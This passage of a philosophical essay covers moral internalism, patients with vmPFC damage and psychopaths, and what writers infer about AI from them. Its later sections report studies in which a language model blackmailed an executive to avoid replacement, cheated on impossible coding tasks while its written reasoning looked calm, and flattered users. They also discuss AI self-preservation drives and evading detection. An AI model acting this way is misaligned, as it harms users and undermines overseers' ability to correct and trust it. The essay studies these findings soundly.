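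She also points out that the patients pass the standard test of understanding beliefs, which requires recognising that someone believes something false. They do worse at spotting social blunders, which requires knowing how a remark will make somebody feel. Their difficulty seems to be with other people's feelings, which gives little reason to doubt what they say about their own beliefs.

Roskies has the stronger argument in this exchange, but her own account is less secure. Like the Iowa researchers, she thinks people need the vmPFC to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. In her view, damage in adulthood cuts the pathway that normally leads from moral thought to emotion and motivation, but leaves the thought intact. She compares the patients to people with hippocampal damage, who have trouble forming new memories but keep many old ones. Nobody doubts that these people believe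 what they remember about their own lives, but they also act on their old memories, for example by answering to their names. The vmPFC patients don't act on their apparent moral beliefs, which is why Cholbi doubted that they held them.

### Judging a story and judging one's own case

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine (2008) thought Roskies had refuted a view that hardly any internalist holds. Miller summarises the exchange in a review of *Moral Psychology, Volume 3*. Kennett and Fine limit internalism to a person's judgments about what she herself ought to do in the situation she believes she is in. On this view, someone who makes such a judgment is motivated to act on it, other things being equal.

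They then objected that Roskies relied mainly on EVR, and that EVR had been judging other people. Eslinger and Damasio had asked him, for example, about a man who stole milk, bread and cheese because he could not afford to feed his three hungry children. EVR called it theft, said it was a matter of principle and suggested that the man should have asked or begged for food. The verdict is clear and reasoned, but it isn't about what EVR himself should do, so an internalist need not expect it to motivate him.

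Faraci and McPherson make the same restriction in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, a general discussion of the subject. They consider only judgments about what one ought to do and set aside judgments about other people's behaviour, so Kennett and Fine didn't invent the restriction just to avoid the problem the patients pose.

Roskies called the restricted thesis "exceedingly weak". She also cited newer studies in which patients imagined themselves in the story, and argued that the patients judged these cases normally but behaved badly in real life. Kashi replies that these cases are still imaginary. Roskies needs a patient who judges that he ought to do something in a real situation and is not moved to do it. Relatives' reports of bad behaviour do not show this, because nobody recorded what the patient thought he ought to do at the time.

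It isn't clear that EVR usually reached a judgment about what he ought to do. After listing several good solutions to a problem, he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. Someone who can argue for each option but never concludes "this is what I ought to do" has not made the judgment that internalists say must motivate him.

The man with the orbitofrontal tumour knew that his sexual conduct was inappropriate, so he comes closer to the case Roskies needs. But he said that pleasure "overrode" his restraint, and internalists have always accepted that stronger motives can override moral ones.

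### No motive, or a motive that leads nowhere?

A patient might judge that he ought to go to work, want to go, and still not get there. Kennett and Fine thought that poor decision-making explained EVR's conduct better than missing moral motivation. EVR needed two hours to get ready in the morning, and shaving and washing his hair could take whole days. He would have lost his job however strongly he felt that he owed it to his employer to be on time. Eslinger and Damasio wrote that he seemed to have no internal programme to start him on routine activities such as dressing and eating. This makes it harder for Roskies to claim that EVR's motivation is sound outside morality.

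Roskies answered that it is unrealistic to expect a deficit in moral motivation alone. EVR's moral failure can be part of a wider failure to turn deliberation into action. If moral judgments motivate by their nature, she argued, they should motivate him even when his other judgments do not. She quoted Bechara and his colleagues, who wrote that vmPFC patients may "say" the right thing but "do" the wrong thing.

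Kashi objects that Bechara's team was writing about a card game, where the "right" choice is the profitable one. He adds that somatic markers only draw attention to good and bad options, while concern for one's own interests supplies the motive. In this second objection, he separates attention from motive too sharply, since Damasio describes markers as pushing people toward some options and away from others.

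Roskies is right that a general failure can include a moral one, but her reply does not show that EVR had no motive. Internalists claim that a sincere moral judgment brings some motivation, not that the person will manage to act on it. To refute them, Roskies needs evidence about motivation itself, and she relied on skin conductance for this.

That part of Roskies's argument has fared worst. The patients in the experiments she cited were playing for money or looking at disturbing pictures, and nobody had asked them for a moral judgment. They also showed skin conductance responses to the pictures when asked whether they liked them. According to Kashi, Roskies conceded in 2008 that this part of her argument was inadequate. Yang, in *Normative Judgement, Normative Motivation and the Case of VM Patient*, thinks skin conductance is probably the wrong measure of motivation in any case. Sweating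 is a sign of arousal, and people can be motivated while calm, as when someone walks to the library to return a book on time.

The later handgrip experiment by Lockwood and colleagues measured motivation more directly, but internalists require only that a person be motivated "at least somewhat", so the patients' reduced effort for a stranger is compatible with their view. The researchers also didn't ask whether the patients thought they ought to help, and a patient who considered helping optional made no moral judgment that could have failed to motivate him.

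In *Motivational Internalism and Normativity*, Jasser (2017) argues that philosophers have no reliable way to separate moral judgments from prudential ones. Wasting one's talents, for instance, could count as either a moral or a prudential failure. She therefore suggests that internalists should talk about what a person thinks he ought to do, all things considered. On her account, neither psychopathy nor vmPFC damage is a clear counterexample to internalism, because the failures in both extend well beyond morality. Patients with vmPFC damage, for example, neglect their own interests as well as other people's.

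But a broader thesis is open to more counterexamples. A patient who concluded that he ought, all things considered, to stay out of a bad investment, yet felt no reluctance to make it, would refute Jasser's version too. The closest cases are the three patients who could say which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. Even they may have thought only "this deck loses money" without concluding "so I ought to stop". Most people go from the first thought to the second without noticing, so the difference is easy to miss.

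### Does moral judgment require imagining one's future?

Gerrans and Kennett, in *Neurosentimentalism and moral agency* (2010), trace the patients' trouble to their sense of themselves over time. They argue that a person can make plans and stick to them only if she can think of herself as someone with a past and a future. She does this through "mental time travel", the ability to relive past experiences and imagine future ones.

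Fileva and Tresan (2019), in *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel*, say that this ability requires a person to actively explore her past or future, so a traumatic flashback doesn't count. She also has to imagine what the experience is like, with herself in it, so expecting to be poor next year isn't enough unless she imagines living through it. In a shorter piece, they give the example of Sally, whose mother kept her away from her father after her parents' divorce. To judge whether her mother was wrong, Sally may try to recall what it was like to be her father's daughter.

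This could explain why EVR described consequences so well in the laboratory but ignored them in his own life. He may have known that a venture was likely to ruin him without being able to imagine himself ruined. Gerrans and Kennett (2017), in *Mental time travel, dynamic evaluation, and moral agency*, say that people who cannot "feel the future" cannot fully imagine themselves in it, and that this impairs their agency. They add that such a loss can be a matter of degree.

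Gerrans and Kennett use the patients to argue against externalists such as Roskies. If a moral judgment is just a belief that may not motivate the person who holds it, someone who cannot mentally travel through time can still make one. The externalist must then either accept that such a person is a moral agent, meaning someone who can deliberate and act for moral reasons, or say that people can make moral judgments without being moral agents. Gerrans and Kennett find both answers implausible.

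Fileva and Tresan see nothing implausible in the second answer. They argue that a person doesn't need to be a moral agent to make moral judgments, and that at least some people with a limited capacity for mental time travel seem able to make them. They note that externalists treat moral requirements rather like the requirements of law or etiquette, which a person can recognise without caring about them. If that comparison is right, it's hard to see why a person would have to imagine an experience to know what morality requires.

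According to Gerrans and Kennett's *Autonoesis and Moral Agency* (2019), Fileva and Tresan partly agree with them that factual knowledge cannot make someone a moral agent unless it is combined with an awareness of oneself over time. The two pairs disagree about whether this awareness has to involve vivid experience.

Another critic, Zarpentine, replies in *Moral Judgement, Agency and Affect* (2016) that Gerrans and Kennett misread the research on the vmPFC and overlook how emotional processes themselves work over time. Somatic markers, for example, carry the effect of an earlier loss into a later choice. If Damasio is right about them, the patients may have lost an emotional link between past and future, without any separate failure of imagination.

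Gerrans and Kennett plausibly explain why the patients run their lives badly, but their explanation of why the patients would be unable to make moral judgments is weaker. Hippocampal damage often impairs the ability to relive the past, yet patients with such damage still gave verdicts on moral dilemmas in an experiment by McCormick and colleagues.

### Smith's version for rational agents

Miller quotes Michael Smith, an influential defender of internalism, as holding that anyone who judges that she morally ought to do something either has some motivation to do it or is "practically irrational". By this Smith means that her motives don't match her own view of what she should do. His view therefore allows for people whose moral judgments don't motivate them, such as a depressed person who knows she should call her mother but cannot make herself want to.

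Smith's version falls on the weak side of Roskies's dilemma, among the forms of internalism she dismissed as uninteresting. Her dismissal would be fair if the patients' only sign of irrationality were their failure to be moved by moral judgments, because Smith's claim would then be true by definition. But they show other signs. In some studies, patients prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A, and EVR could not settle on a way to sort documents. Smith can use these facts to call the patients irrational without mentioning morality.

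His view would be harder to defend if a patient managed their own affairs consistently and sensibly and was unmoved only by what they thought they owed to others. Lockwood's patients come a little closer to this, because they worked about as hard for themselves as the other participants did.

By setting weak forms aside, Roskies leaves out many internalists. Kashi considers which ones remain. Followers of Kant usually add a condition about rationality, as Smith does. Expressivists hold that a moral judgment expresses approval or disapproval, so they reject her assumption that it is a belief. That leaves philosophers who think a moral judgment is a single mental state, sometimes called a "besire", that is both a belief and a desire. If the patients have the belief without the desire, this directly refutes their view, which doesn't allow the two to be separated. A defender could still say that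 the injury destroyed the besire and left an ordinary belief in its place.

### Psychopaths are no clearer a test

A prudent, clear-headed psychopath who admits that his crimes are wrong and doesn't care would seem to be a better example of an amoralist than EVR, but many real psychopaths are far from prudent. Jasser cites one of Cleckley's patients, Chester, who hated confinement but kept behaving in ways that got him confined.

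Researchers also disagree about how well psychopaths understand morality, and the findings of Blair and Aharoni conflict. The best reading may be that the ability to make moral judgments comes in degrees and that psychopaths have only part of it. If so, they do not refute internalism, since their judgments may not be the full moral judgments that internalism is about.

These findings don't clearly support internalism either. An internalist can say that weak moral judgment and weak moral motivation go together, as internalism would predict. But internalism doesn't explain why a man can still sort wrong acts from permitted ones yet so rarely think of the victim. Blair's account, in which people learn morality through others' distress, offers a possible explanation, and externalists can accept it as easily as internalists can.

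### Could any case count against internalism?

Internalists can answer every proposed counterexample in the same way, by saying that a person who isn't moved didn't really make the judgment. Roskies accuses Cholbi of ultimately relying on this response. Cholbi had argued that a person who believes something behaves as believers characteristically do, and that people who believe an act is right are characteristically motivated to do it. He concluded that the patients probably lack the belief, since they are not motivated.

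Roskies asks what "characteristically" means. If it means "always", Cholbi has assumed internalism in order to defend it. If it means "usually", the patients may be exceptions. She adds that people plainly do act against their own judgment, which they could not do if beliefs always showed in behaviour.

The charge of circularity succeeds against anyone who treats missing motivation as proof of missing judgment, because no patient could then count against internalism. It is less damaging to Cholbi's more modest claim. He admitted that he had not shown that the beliefs were absent, and said only that the patients' statements deserve less weight when their feelings and conduct conflict with them. This reasoning is not circular, and we apply it to a colleague who praises punctuality but always arrives late. But it is hard to say how much weight the conduct should carry, and each side tends to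 answer according to its own theory.

Internalists can also say that their claim is about concepts. A bachelor is unmarried by definition, so no survey could find a married one. Similarly, if motivation is part of what we mean by a moral judgment, then a patient who isn't moved hasn't made one, whatever his scans show. But the dispute then becomes one about what people mean by "moral judgment".

Shaun Nichols tested this by describing to students a psychopath called John, who kills for money, knows that hurting people is wrong and says "so what?" Most thought that John really understood that it was wrong. Kashi suspects that they would answer differently about an acquaintance who misses an appointment, agrees that breaking promises is bad and says "so what?" *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions* (Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2014) uses a similar example, a friend who agrees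 that you both have an obligation to give to charity but has no motivation to donate. You might well begin to doubt her sincerity. If people's intuitions change with the example, they can't settle what the concept of moral judgment requires.

Some philosophers have a further reason for denying that an unmoved person makes moral judgments. Jesse Prinz holds that judging cheating to be wrong consists in having a negative emotion towards it, so a person who felt nothing would not be making that judgment. This avoids the circle, provided there is good evidence for the theory. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, examines research on psychopaths, acquired sociopaths and others and finds no compelling evidence that emotion is either necessary or sufficient for moral judgment.

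For a fair test, researchers would need to decide what counts as a moral judgment before they look at anyone's motives. They could put a patient in a real situation like the one in the bank teller story, where he has received too much money and can return it. They would ask him what most people think he should do and, separately, what he thinks he ought to do. If the two answers sometimes differ and he can defend his own, he isn't just repeating common opinion. He should also give the same answer a week later, change it when relevant facts change, and apply it to other people.

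Returning the money should take no planning, perhaps just one press of a button with a reminder at the right moment, so that disorganisation cannot explain a failure to act. Researchers could then gradually reduce what the patient would lose by returning it to almost nothing, and see whether he ever returned it or tried to. They would need to repeat this with several patients, and with comparable choices that benefit only the patient.

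If a patient met every standard for judging that he ought to return the money, but made no effort to do so even when he would lose nothing by trying, an internalist would need the circular argument to deny that his judgment was sincere. Smith could still defend his version of internalism, but only if nonmoral tests showed that the patient was irrational.

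## What have writers concluded about AI from these patients?

Writers on AI have drawn conflicting lessons from Elliot and from psychopaths. Some expect an AI without feelings to be callous, and others expect it to do nothing. Damasio and several colleagues want to build machines that have something to lose, hoping they would come to care about people.

### AI as a psychopath

Journalists popularised the comparison between AI and psychopaths with headlines such as "All AIs are psychopaths". In *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* (2025), the legal scholar Elina Nerantzi asks what the comparison could mean. She accepts that it isn't literal, because psychopaths are conscious human beings and there isn't enough evidence that any AI system is conscious. But she thinks both lack moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion, and can still choose effective means to their ends, an ability she calls instrumental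 rationality.

She compares the "subclinical" psychopath with the "rational agent" of standard AI textbooks. Subclinical psychopaths are callous and manipulative but not especially impulsive or antisocial, and may have successful careers in finance. A rational agent is a system designed to choose whatever action best achieves the goal people have given it. If its goal is to win at chess and blackmailing the opponent would work, nothing in this design rules out blackmail.

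Nerantzi is mainly interested in responsibility. Criminal courts generally hold psychopaths responsible, since they know what they are doing and can choose. Most legal writers deny that an AI system could be responsible, partly because it has no moral emotions. Nerantzi points out that these two positions are hard to reconcile. Either a lack of moral emotion should also count in the psychopath's favour, or it can't by itself excuse the machine, though other differences might, such as the machine's inability to suffer when punished. This argument works even if psychopaths are a poor guide to how AI will behave.

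The comparison is weaker as a prediction of behaviour. Nerantzi calls psychopaths and AI agents "rational calculators of their own interest", but she also says that people assign an AI agent its goals and that it cannot reassess them. An agent may do as much damage as a swindler who wants money for himself, but whether it does depends on its assigned goal and on what its designers made it weigh against that goal.

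Her evidence about psychopaths also has a flaw. She writes that they treat all offences as breaches of convention, but the psychopathic offenders in Blair's 1995 experiment treated conventional offences as moral ones, calling them wrong even when the authorities allowed them.

Stewart (2024) makes a much stronger claim in *The human biological advantage over AI*. He argues that only a living creature with a central nervous system can feel pain, fear or love, and that only a creature with such feelings can fully understand what its actions do to others. Reliable ethics, he says, depends on this understanding. In his view, an AI system that imitated empathy would resemble a psychopath who wins someone's trust and then exploits them without regret. Even if it behaved well, a new calculation could change its conduct at any moment. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*,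 an article for the University of Southern California, likewise calls AI agents sociopathic "by their very nature" because they feel nothing.

But psychopaths have central nervous systems, so having one doesn't make a person decent. Stewart could reply that a nervous system is necessary for ethics but not sufficient. Studying psychopaths can't establish that, because they all have one. To test his claim, we would need to know how something without a nervous system behaves.

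The feelings that psychopaths keep also weaken the inference from psychopaths to machines. A man without compassion may hurt people because he is greedy, bored or resentful. Many patients with vmPFC damage also get angry easily. A machine that felt nothing would lack greed and resentment as well as compassion. It might still harm people in pursuit of a goal, but not for the psychopath's typical reasons.

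### AI that never acts

*Caring Machines* reaches the opposite conclusion. This short essay is one of 186 replies in *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), a collection from Edge, a website that publishes scientists' opinions. The essay's author is almost certainly Abigail Marsh, whom Edge lists among the contributors as a psychologist at Georgetown University.

Marsh argues that deciding requires wanting one outcome more than another, and that wanting is a feeling. People choose between an apple and an orange, for example, from a vague sense of preferring one, not by using a formula. Elliot lost his emotional capacities, she says, and so struggled to decide what to eat for lunch or which pen to use. She compares him to severely depressed people who stay in bed for days because they don't expect to enjoy anything. On this view, a machine that could think but not feel would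 be in the same position permanently and would never rise up against anyone, so only machines with feelings are dangerous.

Elliot's case doesn't support such a strong conclusion. After his operation he started several businesses and remarried, and Lockwood's patients worked about as hard for themselves as healthy people did. People with this damage seem to choose badly and sometimes can't decide, but they still seem to want things.

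Marsh's argument also assumes that every motive is felt. A chess program assigns a number to each possible move and plays the move with the highest number, whether or not it really wants to win or really decides anything. A program that controlled bank transfers or a power station could do serious damage by choosing its actions the same way. Elliot's difficulties are evidence about how human brains choose, and a machine may choose by another method.

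### A tension in Nerantzi's argument

Nerantzi uses both Elliot and the psychopath, and they support different predictions. Early in her paper, she cites Elliot to show that making decisions requires emotion. She describes him as emotionally numb, "helplessly paralysed" by trivial choices and irrationally prone to risk. Later she describes AI agents as efficient calculators with no moral emotions to distract them from their goals. But if decisions require emotion, an AI system without any should be as helpless as Elliot.

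Nerantzi could answer that psychopaths lack only the moral emotions. A subclinical psychopath still wants money and enjoys success, so he has the emotions needed to make decisions. This explains how he can be both callous and effective, but it doesn't apply to AI systems, which Nerantzi says lack moral emotions because they cannot feel at all. By her own account, they also lack the ordinary emotions that let the psychopath make decisions.

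A better answer is that people need emotion to make decisions but machines do not. That removes the contradiction, but it also weakens the evidence for calling AI amoral, because Nerantzi relies on research about people to argue that moral emotions are crucial for moral behaviour. If a machine can make good decisions without the emotions people need to make them, it might also behave morally without the emotions people need to do so. Evidence from Elliot or from psychopaths cannot show whether it would.

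This difficulty doesn't undermine her argument about legal responsibility, which requires only that some AI systems pursue goals effectively without moral emotions, whatever the explanation.

### Giving a machine something to lose

Damasio's own proposal starts from the body. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, note that engineers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. Living things have their own goal of staying alive, which they pursue through homeostasis, the regulation of temperature, energy and other bodily states within limits that allow survival. In creatures with minds, feelings express how well homeostasis is going.

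Man and Damasio propose machines that regulate themselves in a similar way. They draw on soft robotics, the design of robots made from flexible materials, some of which can detect damage or repair themselves. Such a machine might acquire a motive and a way to evaluate its own behaviour, and so come to care about what it does. They claim only that it would have "equivalents to feeling", which leaves open whether it would feel anything.

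In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, try to extend the idea from machines that look after themselves to machines that have empathy for others. They criticise developers for teaching machines to recognise emotions and display sympathy while ignoring affect, the feeling itself. They think this encourages sociopathic behaviour, because a sociopath can also read people's feelings and say the right words. They conclude that AI must be both vulnerable and fully empathic.

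The group's publications suggest four steps from vulnerability to empathy:

1. Engineers give the machine internal states that can go wrong, such as its energy level, and make it responsible for keeping them within safe limits.
2. The machine treats any departure from those limits as bad and any return to them as good, so it has a motive to act.
3. It learns to recognise when someone else is in a bad state.
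4. It treats the other's bad state as partly its own, so it now has a motive to help.

In Crable's article, Damasio describes the last step, saying that an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

Crable also describes a simpler version, in which undesirable actions upset the machine's internal balance and good ones restore it. This machine would have no empathy and would avoid harming people for the same reason a child avoids a hot stove. Its designers would have to decide in advance which actions should upset its balance, and they would miss some. Jonas Kaplan, another co-author of the 2023 paper, tells Crable that a flexible system will do harmful things nobody anticipated.

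Evidence from these patients gives only limited support for building an AI with a real body. People with pure autonomic failure, for instance, did well at the Iowa Gambling Task without normal bodily reactions, so software that represents the AI's condition might be enough.

### Would it put its own survival first?

The obvious objection is that a machine with its own survival at stake may put that survival ahead of everyone else's. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper that Man and Damasio cite, that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, because a system that has been switched off can't achieve anything. Man and Damasio would make self-preservation a goal in its own right. Crable warns that threatening to shut down a misbehaving AI might only teach it to avoid detection. The same problem arises for a machine that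 has learned to regard its own breakdown as bad, since its operators may one day need to turn it off.

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) uses simulated agents that learn by trial and error to test whether self-regulation leads to helping. In the simplest experiment, the Possessor has food and can eat it or pass it to its Partner, which has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every step, high energy has a one in ten chance of becoming low, and it then stays low until the agent eats.

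The Possessor earns a reward whenever it reduces its "drive", a number that measures how far its energy is from the ideal level. In some versions of the experiment, the researchers added half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's:

*total drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive*

Suppose drive is 0 when energy is high and 1 when it is low, and only the Partner's energy is low. An agent that counts only its own drive is already at 0, so it gains nothing by passing the food. With the added term, its total drive is 0.5, and feeding the Partner lowers it to 0. The researchers compared four versions.

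| Version | Can the Possessor see its Partner's energy? | Does the Partner's need add to its drive? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | No | No | Rarely shared food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely shared food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Shared often, without knowing when the Partner needed it |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Shared mainly when the Partner needed it |

In two more experiments, agents had to carry food along a line or across a field, and again they helped a partner only when the researchers linked the agents' drives. These agents are very simple, so the results may not carry over to more complex systems. Still, they support the objection, because the agents' own needs never led them to help, even when they could see that a partner was starving. Marsh makes a similar point in the Edge essay, where she says that sharks and dolphins both feel, but only dolphins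 feel for others. She concludes that anyone who builds a machine with feelings must also make it able to care.

Linking the drives does not fully answer the objection either. If both agents are low, the Possessor reduces its total drive by 1 when it eats and by only 0.5 when it passes the food, so it gets more immediate reward from feeding itself. If designers gave the other agent's needs more weight than the machine's own, the machine's good conduct would depend on the weight they chose, and it is unclear what its vulnerability would add.

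Later work suggests that cooperation doesn't require vulnerability at all. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, studied agents that played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate. They get 3 points each if both do and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. The researchers set a number, λ, for how much each agent cared about the other's points:

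*value of a move = (1 − λ) × own expected points + λ × the other's expected points*

Against a partner who cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 × (1 − λ), so in a single round cooperating is better once λ exceeds 0.4. In the simulations, two agents that cared enough about each other kept cooperating. Agents with λ at zero mostly defected, even if they had learned to predict what their opponents would do. The researchers set the amount of concern directly, without modeling shared feelings or giving the agents any survival needs.

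Their agents could also be exploited, which matters for any proposal to build concern into a machine. In a single round against a partner who defects, an agent with λ above 0.2 still does better by its own measure if it cooperates, so it would keep giving the other player 5 points and getting none. Albarracin and colleagues found that when one agent cared much more than the other, the less caring agent exploited the more caring one.

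A machine whose drives are linked to a person's also has to infer that person's internal state, which it cannot read directly. In Yoshida and Man's *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), agents learned to infer a partner's state from its outward displays of emotion by working backwards from how their own states produced such displays. This works only if the agent and its partner are similar enough. A robot's low battery and a person's grief have little in common, so a robot that used itself as the model could easily misunderstand the person.

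### Does consciousness guarantee concern?

Some researchers hope that a conscious machine would treat people well because it would know what suffering is like. *Artificial consciousness* (2023) discusses this hope and a serious drawback, that such a machine might itself suffer. For that reason, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on artificial consciousness until 2050.

Acquired sociopathy provides an argument against expecting concern from consciousness alone:

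1. People with acquired sociopathy are conscious. They talk about their experiences, enjoy things and get angry.
2. Some of them have little or no concern for the people they hurt.
3. If consciousness guaranteed concern for others, no conscious person would lack it.
4. Therefore, consciousness does not guarantee concern for others.

The argument needs only one clear case, and Franz Binz is the better example. Binz, a furrier, enjoyed frightening his fellow patients after his fall, and he must have noticed their fear to enjoy it. Elliot isn't a clear case because he was pleasant and showed no wish to hurt anybody, and neither are Lockwood's patients, who did some work for a stranger. Psychopaths are further examples that don't depend on a brain injury.

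Binz may have known that his victims were afraid without being vividly aware of what their fear felt like, and his case can't rule out that this fuller awareness would have moved him. But that would mean a person can be conscious and know that others are suffering without having this awareness. An engineer who had built a conscious machine would still have to give it that awareness.

Stewart also denies that consciousness would be enough, but for a different reason. In Stewart's view, a conscious machine would still lack the nervous system that lets people feel the consequences of what they do. But Binz had both consciousness and a nervous system, though an injured one, and most psychopaths have both with no visible brain damage. What Binz and psychopaths lack must therefore be more specific than consciousness or a nervous system.

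The patients can't show whether consciousness is necessary for concern, because all of them are conscious. Finding out would require studying something that was not conscious but reliably acted for the good of others. The simulated agents may already have concern without consciousness if concern means a pattern of helpful action, and perhaps if it means having a motive to help. They don't have it if concern means feeling compassion, which by definition requires consciousness. Nerantzi and Stewart both cite the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who holds that a person must have experienced pain to understand what it means to inflict it. She may be right about understanding what pain is like, but it is less clear that a machine would need this understanding to treat someone's pain as a reason to stop.

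It is also unclear whether the right kind of feeling would be enough. Binz took pleasure in other people's fear, so the feeling would have to be something like compassion. Most of the vmPFC patients in Beadle's experiment used sympathetic words about the bereaved father, but few became more generous. They may have felt compassion that was too weak to affect their offers or no longer influenced what they did. Or they may have only been describing his sadness, in which case the experiment doesn't show what compassion would have led them to do.

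## Does the comparison fit present AI systems?

The AI systems that most people now use are language models, which first learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers then train them further to play the part of a helpful assistant, and may connect them to tools so that they can act as agents, for example by writing and testing software. These systems can usually state moral rules, apply them to a described case and give reasons, as EVR could, but the other parts of the comparison are less exact.

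| Part | Patient with adult vmPFC damage | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Stored moral knowledge | Largely intact, learned while the emotions still worked | Learned from text and from later training |
| Signal that gives options value | On Damasio's account, missing in complex social situations | Internal patterns that shift the model's preferences |
| Link from value to action | Unreliable, especially when someone else benefits | Weak in some small models, stronger after more training or reasoning |
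| Felt experience | Present, though some emotions seem weaker | Unknown |

Nobody doubts that the patients feel something, but the experiments on language models measure what a model's internal states do and can't show whether the model feels anything.

### A body that was never there

EVR had normal emotions for 35 years while he learned how to treat people. A language model never had a body, so it never had the capacity he lost. In this it is more like the two young adults who had prefrontal damage from infancy. But those two did badly on spoken moral tests, which suggested to the Iowa researchers that children need emotion to learn right from wrong.

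Language models show that a system can learn to state moral rules without a childhood or a body. This is weak evidence about how children learn them, though. People with ordinary emotions wrote most of the text that models are trained on, so a model may pick up the results of their emotional learning without repeating it. Models are also trained on far more language than any child hears.

### Can a system without a body play the card game?

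Elliot could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort documents, whereas present AI agents can keep working through long programming sessions and operate ordinary computer programs by clicking through menus. If these agents feel nothing, they are evidence against Abigail Marsh's claim that a machine without feelings would never act. Marsh could reply that they must have feelings, but then their ability to act would be her only evidence for those feelings.

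Language models also do well at the Iowa Gambling Task. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave an 80-card version to five models released in 2024 and early 2025, and to 120 people in Xi'an (*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*). All five models did better than the people. In the last ten rounds, people took about 62 per cent of their cards from the two good decks, GPT-4o took 71 per cent, and the other four models took about 96 or 97 per cent.

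Before every choice, the researchers showed the models a list of their earlier choices and the results, which gave them a large advantage over human players, who have to remember these. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of the game. Li and colleagues reworded the instructions and changed the payoffs to reduce this problem, but a model could still have recognised the general design.

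Even so, the result fits Tiago Maia and James McClelland's view that a player can do well by knowing which decks are bad, though it doesn't show that people normally play that way. When Li and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the choices, four of the five language models appeared to react more strongly to losses than people did, so a system can evidently give losses a lot of weight without a bodily response such as sweating.

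The same study gives a reason for caution about diagnosing a machine from its test scores. In a second game, players bet on which colour of box hid a coin, and the language models barely changed their bets as the odds improved. Clinicians see that pattern in people with addiction or depression. But two of the models came close to always betting the maximum on the likelier colour, which gives the best expected score in this game, so their steady bets may have been good strategy.

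### Emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5

If a language model has something like a somatic marker, it should be an internal signal that makes some options more attractive than others. The best evidence for such signals comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study in which Anthropic researchers looked for them in the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

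A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers. The researchers had Claude write 1,200 short stories about each of 171 emotions, then fed the stories back in and averaged the numbers for each emotion. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left a distinctive pattern for each one that they called an emotion vector. These vectors responded to more than emotional words. For example, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose of painkiller a user reported taking rose from safe to dangerous.

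The researchers then added or subtracted vectors while the model was running, a technique called steering. This let them test whether the patterns influenced behaviour or merely accompanied it.

| Test | Steering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between activities | "Blissful" added | Preference score rose by 212 points |
| | "Hostile" added | Preference score fell by 303 points |
| Blackmail in a fictional company | None | 22% |
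| | "Desperate" added | 72% |
| | "Calm" subtracted | 66% |
| | "Calm" added | 0% |
| Cheating on impossible programming tasks | "Desperate" strongly subtracted | About 5% |
| | "Desperate" strongly added | About 70% |

The preference scores work like chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a gain of 212 points would raise the model's chance of choosing an option from 50 to about 77 per cent. In the blackmail test, the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. In the programming tests, no honest solution could pass, so the model had to admit failure or cheat. Steering with the "loving" vector made the model more likely to flatter users and agree with their delusions, and subtracting the vector made it harsher.

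Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the blackmail test used an early, unreleased version of the model. The released version rarely blackmails anyone. The 22 per cent rate therefore doesn't apply to the released version, but the changes under steering are still evidence that the vectors affect behaviour.

These vectors have some of the properties Damasio attributed to markers. They make options more or less attractive, and they can affect behavior without showing in what the model writes. After the researchers added the "desperate" vector, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. But Damasio's markers come from a person's own past rewards and punishments, while the vectors come largely from text about other people. The vectors also don't represent a body, so they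 don't match even his "as-if" loop, in which the brain imitates a bodily state.

The vectors also mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and the same vector represents an emotion whether it belongs to the assistant, the user or a character in a story. A person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas a language model can reactivate the same pattern from the earlier text, which may produce steady behaviour without a lasting mood.

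The misconduct also mostly had a different cause from the patients'. Damasio attributes their bad choices to a missing signal, while Claude behaved worse when researchers added desperation. Subtracting nervousness came closer to acquired sociopathy. It made blackmail more common, and the model expressed few of the moral doubts it usually raised even when it went ahead. Researchers could imitate brain damage better by suppressing all the emotion vectors together, and could then test whether the model could still explain what was right while behaving worse.

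The researchers use *functional emotions* to mean behaviour that these patterns produce and that resembles an emotional person's. They say explicitly that this does not imply any experience of emotion. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise describes the findings as evidence about "emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions".

Being able to read an emotion from a model's internal numbers is weak evidence that the model has a rich concept of it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports a similar exercise using static word vectors, lists of numbers that record only which words tend to occur near each other. Averages of these lists could also identify the emotion in a story, even when the story never named it. For example, words about losing a job, losing a wife and facing arrest are enough to suggest that a man is desperate. The steering results don't depend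 on the model having a rich concept of the emotion, because they show what happens when someone changes the model's internal numbers.

### Adding an emotion to a memory

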